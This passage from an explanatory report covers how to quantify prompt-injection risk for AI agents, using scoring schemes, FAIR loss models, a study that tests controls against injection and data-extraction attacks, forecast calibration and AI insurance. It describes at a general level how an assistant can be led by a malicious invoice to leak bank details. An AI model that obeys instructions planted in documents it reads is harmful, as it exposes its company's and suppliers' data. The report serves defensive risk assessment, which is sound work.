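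The weights have little data behind them either. Adversa AI says its weights are calibrated to current threats but also reflect editorial judgement. OWASP describes its value of 0.67 for strong defences as provisional. It also surveyed its own contributors about which risks were most severe, and their answers don't match its worked examples very well. Contributors put goal manipulation near the top and cascading failures near the bottom, but the goal manipulation example scores 7.1 and the cascading failures example scores 9.4. Each example covers only one scenario, so the mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, but it gives little support to OWASP's description of the survey as an "external validation signal".

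Scores for the same agent can also differ between raters. Adversa AI acknowledges this but doesn't say how large the differences are. If a second rater gave the accounts-payable assistant one point less for isolation and one less for monitoring, its defence total would fall to 6 and it would move from "Tight Operator" to "Humble Provider", the quadrant for limited agents with weak defences. The team can easily check for this by having two people score the assistant separately and reporting both results.

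### When a rough order is enough

Supporters can reply that these schemes are meant to help people decide what to look at first. Neelou and colleagues call a quadrant placement a starting point for discussion, not a final verdict. Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls* suggests using the scores to draw up shortlists and prioritise security work. A rough order is often good enough for that, because starting with the third-worst agent instead of the worst does little harm if the team will get to both within a month.

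The check for the lethal trifecta may be the most useful part of AIRQ, and it needs the least judgement. Anyone with access to an agent's settings can do it. If an agent has all three abilities but doesn't need one of them, the company can remove that one without knowing how often attacks succeed, because removing it is a good decision whether the rate is 0.1% or 10%. For example, the accounts-payable team could take the email tool out of conversations in which a clerk only wants a summary.

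But a check that 98% of agents fail can't rank them. The company with 40 agents would also have to find out which data each agent can reach and which of its actions are irreversible. Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring each agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has set it up, because the two scores can differ by several points. The second score is the relevant one for a company ranking its own agents.

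Scores are not enough when a decision depends on the size of a risk. The finance director can't use a score of 2.14 to decide whether a $20,000 control for the assistant is worth buying, because the score contains neither an attack rate nor a cost.

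## Converting the measurements into a yearly probability and loss

A finance director deciding whether to spend $20,000 on a control needs to know how likely a harmful leak is and what it would cost. The accounts-payable team can estimate both by multiplying figures it already has. Each figure is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty, so the team needs a range for every input and for both estimates.

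### The loss model

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a well-known method for this calculation. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". It splits the frequency into how often someone acts in a way that could cause a loss, and the chance that such an act does cause one. For the assistant, that second chance is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that nobody contains. The expected number of harmful leaks per year (λ) is therefore the earlier formula for expected yearly loss without its cost term, and it gives a yearly probability:

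chance of at least one harmful leak in a year = 1 − e^(−λ)

This conversion assumes that leaks happen independently. For rare events, the yearly probability is almost the same as λ, the expected number of leaks a year, and the FAIR Institute treats one event in 20 years as a 5% yearly chance. The conversion matters when λ is large, because two expected leaks a year can't mean a 200% chance of a leak.

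FAIR can also estimate an attack's chance of success by comparing the attacker's capability with the strength of the defence. It assumes the attack always succeeds if the capability exceeds the strength. That assumption fits language models poorly, because a model may resist the same text nine times and follow it on the tenth. The standard lets analysts work at whatever level of detail they have data for, so the team uses its measured success rate instead.

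### The assistant's yearly estimate

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious documents per year | 5 | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that one succeeds | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| Share of successes that nobody contains | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Expected harmful leaks per year | 0.001 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.1% | 6% | 86% |

The best guess of 20 documents comes from the production logs. The high figure allows for fraudsters whose wording the detector catches only one time in ten, and the low figure allows for most of the confirmed attacks being pranks. For the success rate, the team starts from its test interval of 0.3% to 2.9% and makes a judgement to lower both ends by about a third, because ordinary fraudsters can't practise on a copy of the assistant.

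For containment, suppose the team separately tested the block on emails to unfamiliar addresses, and 6 of 20 emails got through because the company had written to those addresses before. The 95% interval for the share that gets through is about 15% to 52%. The team lowers this to 10% to 50% because a clerk may occasionally notice a leak in time to prevent harm.

The cost needs a range too. FAIR distinguishes between losses caused directly by an event and later losses caused by other people's reactions to it. Suppose every harmful leak costs $50,000 in investigation and calls to suppliers. In a quarter of cases, a supplier also loses a payment to the fraudster and claims $400,000 from the company. The average cost is $150,000, but each leak costs either $50,000 or $450,000.

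The expected yearly loss is $9,000 with the best-guess inputs, $150 with the low inputs, and $300,000 with the high inputs. The director may find it more useful to know that, with the best-guess inputs, the company has about a 94% chance of losing nothing in a year, a 4% chance of losing around $50,000, and a 1.5% chance of losing $450,000 or more.

### Which input matters most

The team can change one input at a time and hold the others at their best guesses:

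| Input changed | Yearly chance at its low value | Yearly chance at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious documents | 1.5% | 45% |
| Chance of success | 1.2% | 11% |
| Share not contained | 2.0% | 9.5% |

The number of attacks causes most of the spread, and it is also the input that the team's red teaming can't measure.

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst at once, so the full span of 0.1% to 86% exaggerates the uncertainty. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a fairer range by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose the team is 90% sure of each range, treats the inputs as independent, and gives each a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then 90% of the results lie between 0.4% and 37%.

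The average over all the results is about 9%, and the expected number of leaks is 0.12 a year, twice the figure from the best guesses. The simulation produces a higher figure because the range for attacks extends much further above 20 than below it. Multiplying only the best guesses will understate the risk whenever the ranges extend further upward like this.

If the team learned that exactly 20 malicious documents arrive each year, the range would shrink to between 0.7% and 11%. If it instead learned that exactly 30% of successes escape containment, the range would be 0.7% to 41%. Testing the block 200 times rather than 20 would take little effort but would barely help the director. The team should focus on planting test attacks with unusual wording in the live system, because undetected attacks account for the top of the range.

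A control can also narrow the range. Suppose the team's alarm for emails containing someone else's account number also held those emails back, and this stopped 95% of the leaks that now escape. With every input at its high value, the yearly chance would fall from 86% to about 10%, without the team having to find out how many attacks arrive.

### A study that put a price on controls

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, used a similar model to compare three defences. They built a question-answering service on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters. It could search 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. Garak, an open-source testing tool, then attacked the service in five ways:

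- asking for personal data
- hiding instructions in text that the service retrieves
- injecting instructions directly
- using a second model to write prompts that make the service fail
- trying to make the model repeat the attacker's text, which the paper calls divergence

The researchers ran these attacks with no defence and then with each of three defences. Access control made the personal records unavailable to the search. Redaction used Microsoft's Presidio software to remove sensitive details from retrieved text before it reached the model. The third defence, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, checked the finished answer against a set of rules.

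| Attack | Trials | Assumed loss (minimum, most likely, maximum) | Successes, no control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | $5,000, $50,000, $500,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Hidden instructions | 160 | $1,000, $20,000, $200,000 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Direct injection | 500 | $1,000, $10,000, $150,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Model-written prompts | 25 | $500, $5,000, $100,000 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
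| Divergence | 180 | $100, $1,000, $10,000 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| **Total expected loss** | | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| **Loss avoided per dollar spent** | | | | $9.83 | $5.97 | $0.05 |

To turn successes into money, Moulton and colleagues first estimated each attack's chance of success with Laplace's rule of succession:

chance of success = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

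The rule avoids an estimate of zero. With access control, for instance, none of the 50 attempts to get personal data succeeded, but the rule still estimates a 1.9% chance of success. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulated attacks of each kind. For each successful attack, the simulation drew a loss from a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at the minimum and maximum.

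The average of a triangular distribution is the sum of its minimum, most likely and maximum values divided by three, so anyone can check the expected losses by hand. For personal data, the average is $185,000, and 98% of that is about $181,000, which matches the simulation. The simulation was needed only to estimate how likely the larger losses were.

The dollar figures rest mostly on assumptions. The paper takes its loss ranges from IBM's 2024 breach report, but the average breach in IBM's 2025 edition cost $4.44 million, so the figures must have been scaled down. Moulton and colleagues assigned each control the same flat cost of $30,000 a year so that only effectiveness would differ, but the resulting returns can't show which control is the better buy.

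The model also leaves out attack frequency and containment. It calculates the loss from one attempt of each kind and divides the savings by a yearly cost, which assumes exactly one attempt of each kind per year. If each kind came once a decade, access control would save $0.98 for every dollar spent and no longer pay for itself.

Access control had an unfair advantage as well. The researchers simulated it by hiding the records from every request, so the service had no personal data to leak and none to give to authorised staff. They assumed that the controls would leave the service useful but didn't test this. Hiding the records also stopped all 500 direct injections, which is odd because those attacks shouldn't need the records to work.

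The order of the three controls is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Access control did at least as well as redaction against the three attacks that cost the most, and the guardrails, as configured, had almost no effect, so changing the loss ranges would rarely alter the order. But in three of the five classes, every attack on the unprotected service succeeded, so the success rates are a poor guide to an assistant that resists 99% of attacks.

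### Checking a probability against what happens

One leak-free year can't show whether a 6% forecast was right, so forecasters check many forecasts together. The first paper on the *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) did this with a calibration plot, which groups forecasts by predicted probability and compares each group with the outcomes. If the model is well calibrated, attackers will exploit about 20% of the software flaws it gives a 20% chance of exploitation.

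Calibration isn't enough by itself. A forecaster who gave every flaw the same average probability would be perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing what to fix. The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 6% forecast scores 0.88 after a year with a leak and 0.0036 after a year without one. A 0.1% forecast would score almost the same as the 6% forecast after a year without a leak. By the rule of three, the accounts-payable team would need about 50 years without a leak to rule out a yearly rate of 0.06, but the assistant will change within a year.

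EPSS can do far better because it covers so many cases. It estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a published software flaw within 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which drew on 192,035 flaws and 6.4 million records of exploitation activity, each pairing a flaw with a date. The researchers trained the model on data up to October 2022, made forecasts on 1 December and compared them with what happened over the next 30 days. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0162.

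That score looks nearly perfect partly because most flaws aren't attacked. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 flaws that month, or about 4%, so a forecast of 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. EPSS still cut that error by roughly 60%.

The forecasts also save work. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, a company that fixes every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more has to fix about half of all scored flaws. Using EPSS, it could catch roughly the same share of exploited flaws by fixing only 6%. Version 5 followed in June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scores more than 318,000 flaws and raised the model's ranking score from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data, where random guessing would get about 0.025.

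| What forecasting needs | Software flaws | Prompt injection | Shadow AI leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed identifiers | A CVE number for each published flaw | Rare, and the same text may work on one assistant and fail on another | None |
| Many comparable cases | Hundreds of thousands | Perhaps 20 a year at one company | Thousands of policy violations, but few known harms |
| Observed outcomes | Sensors around the world record attempts every day | Tool logs show some leaks, but many attacks go unnoticed | Harm may come months later, outside the company |

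EPSS also has gaps. Jacobs and colleagues count any attempt to exploit a flaw, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Most of their sensors recognise only attacks that somebody has already described. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* notes a similar limit in the company's own records, where "no observed activity" means only that nobody saw any.

An equivalent for prompt injection would therefore supply only the first input to the loss model, but that input causes most of the team's uncertainty. To create it, companies would have to pool the malicious documents they find, with dates and enough detail to recognise the same technique elsewhere.

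Until then, the team can score its forecasts of things that happen often. Before each quarter, it can write down 90% ranges for the number of attacks reviewers will confirm, the success rate of the next set of attack texts and the share of planted documents the detector will catch. After 40 such forecasts, about 36 of the ranges should contain the result. If only 24 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the ones in the team's yearly estimate probably are too, although this doesn't test the 6% itself.

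### How insurers manage without loss histories

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have few for AI agents, as Reuters reported in *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026). Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) add in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that claims data would quickly go out of date because agents change so fast. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in this market, though many co-authors come from insurers, universities and AI developers.

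Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues report that regulators had approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers filed. Insurers don't necessarily use the forms they file, and in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), an executive who helped write the standard exclusions didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

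A leak of bank details would more likely fall under the company's cyber policy. Reuters found that cyber insurers were more often clarifying how existing wording applies to AI than excluding it. In December, the law firm Stewarts wrote in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that cyber policies did not yet commonly exclude cover for victims of autonomous AI attacks. The payout may still be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a policy with $5 million in cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

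Insurers also tend to write cyber policies on the assumption that somebody gained unauthorised access. An attacker sends the malicious invoice, but the assistant uses its own valid permissions to look up and send the bank details. The company should ask its insurer in writing whether that counts as unauthorised access.

Other insurers sell separate AI policies. In February, Chaucer and Armilla (2026) announced a scheme that separates AI liability from cyber cover, with AI limits of $25 million or more. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy, available from January 2027, that explicitly covers events including adversarial manipulation and unauthorised data exposure. It can also cover money lost when someone manipulates an AI agent into making a payment.

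Trout and colleagues propose pricing such policies by multiplying severity, probability and usage, then adjusting for the system's design, the industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses together. Because claims data are missing, insurers would use red teaming to estimate how bad a failure could get and ordinary performance tests to estimate how often failures occur. This works better for accidents than for attacks, because an agent that handles twice as many documents will probably make about twice as many mistakes, but fraudsters don't send attacks in proportion to a company's usage. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

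AIUC already uses tests in this way. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says that the voice software company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations to earn the certification behind its policy. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It compares this with credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own business. Outside involvement is growing. In October, the American accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

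Academic researchers also have few real claims to work from. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task from a record of the agent's actions and what the customer stands to lose. Among simulated customers, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. But the researchers generated the losses from their own rules, so the result doesn't show that the method would predict real claims. Their more useful point is that an insurer can price only an agent with a defined role, limited permissions and comparable past tasks. The accounts-payable assistant meets those conditions better than a general-purpose agent would.

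An insurer can sell these policies without knowing the probability of a loss, because it can cap the payout and charge extra for its uncertainty. The company can still use a quote as an outside opinion to compare with its own. If an insurer would charge $15,000 a year to cover a single loss of $450,000, it presumably expects to pay less often than once every 30 years.

### Whether a wide range is worth having

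Security specialists have argued about this since long before chatbots existed. The Risk.net article *Modelling cyber risk* summarises the objection to FAIR as a complaint that its results are still guesswork. Supporters answer that the alternative is also guesswork and gives people less to check. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* describes how the Swiss telecoms company's security team found colour-coded ratings biased and couldn't say what "red" or "high" meant.

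Suppose the $20,000 control costs that much each year and would prevent 80% of harmful leaks. At an average of $150,000 per leak, it pays for itself only if the company would otherwise expect more than about 0.17 leaks a year. With the best guesses for the other inputs, it would take about 56 malicious documents a year to produce that many leaks. The director doesn't need to know whether the true number is 12 or 40, because the control wouldn't pay for itself at either number. Averaged over the whole simulation, the control prevents about $14,500 in losses a year, which is less than it costs, so the director should probably turn it down.

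Suppose a colleague thinks the high figure for malicious documents should be 2,000 instead of 200. Nobody has evidence against this, since the figure concerns attacks that the detector misses. With that change, the average saving rises to about $128,000 and the control looks well worth its price. Running the simulation a million times wouldn't settle the disagreement, because extra runs only give a more precise estimate of what the team's guesses imply.

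The supporters still have the better case. A "high" rating would have hidden the disagreement, while the calculation shows that the decision to buy depends on how many attacks go unseen, which the team can investigate. The critics' warning applies to how the team reports the result. If the director hears only "9%", it will sound like a measurement. The team should report the 0.4% to 37% range with the estimate, list the inputs based on judgement, and say that a much larger number of unseen attacks would reverse the recommendation.

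For shadow AI, the critics are mostly right. A simulation could turn the 2,000-person company's range of 0.3% to 93% into an average, but the result would depend almost entirely on how much weight somebody gave to each end.
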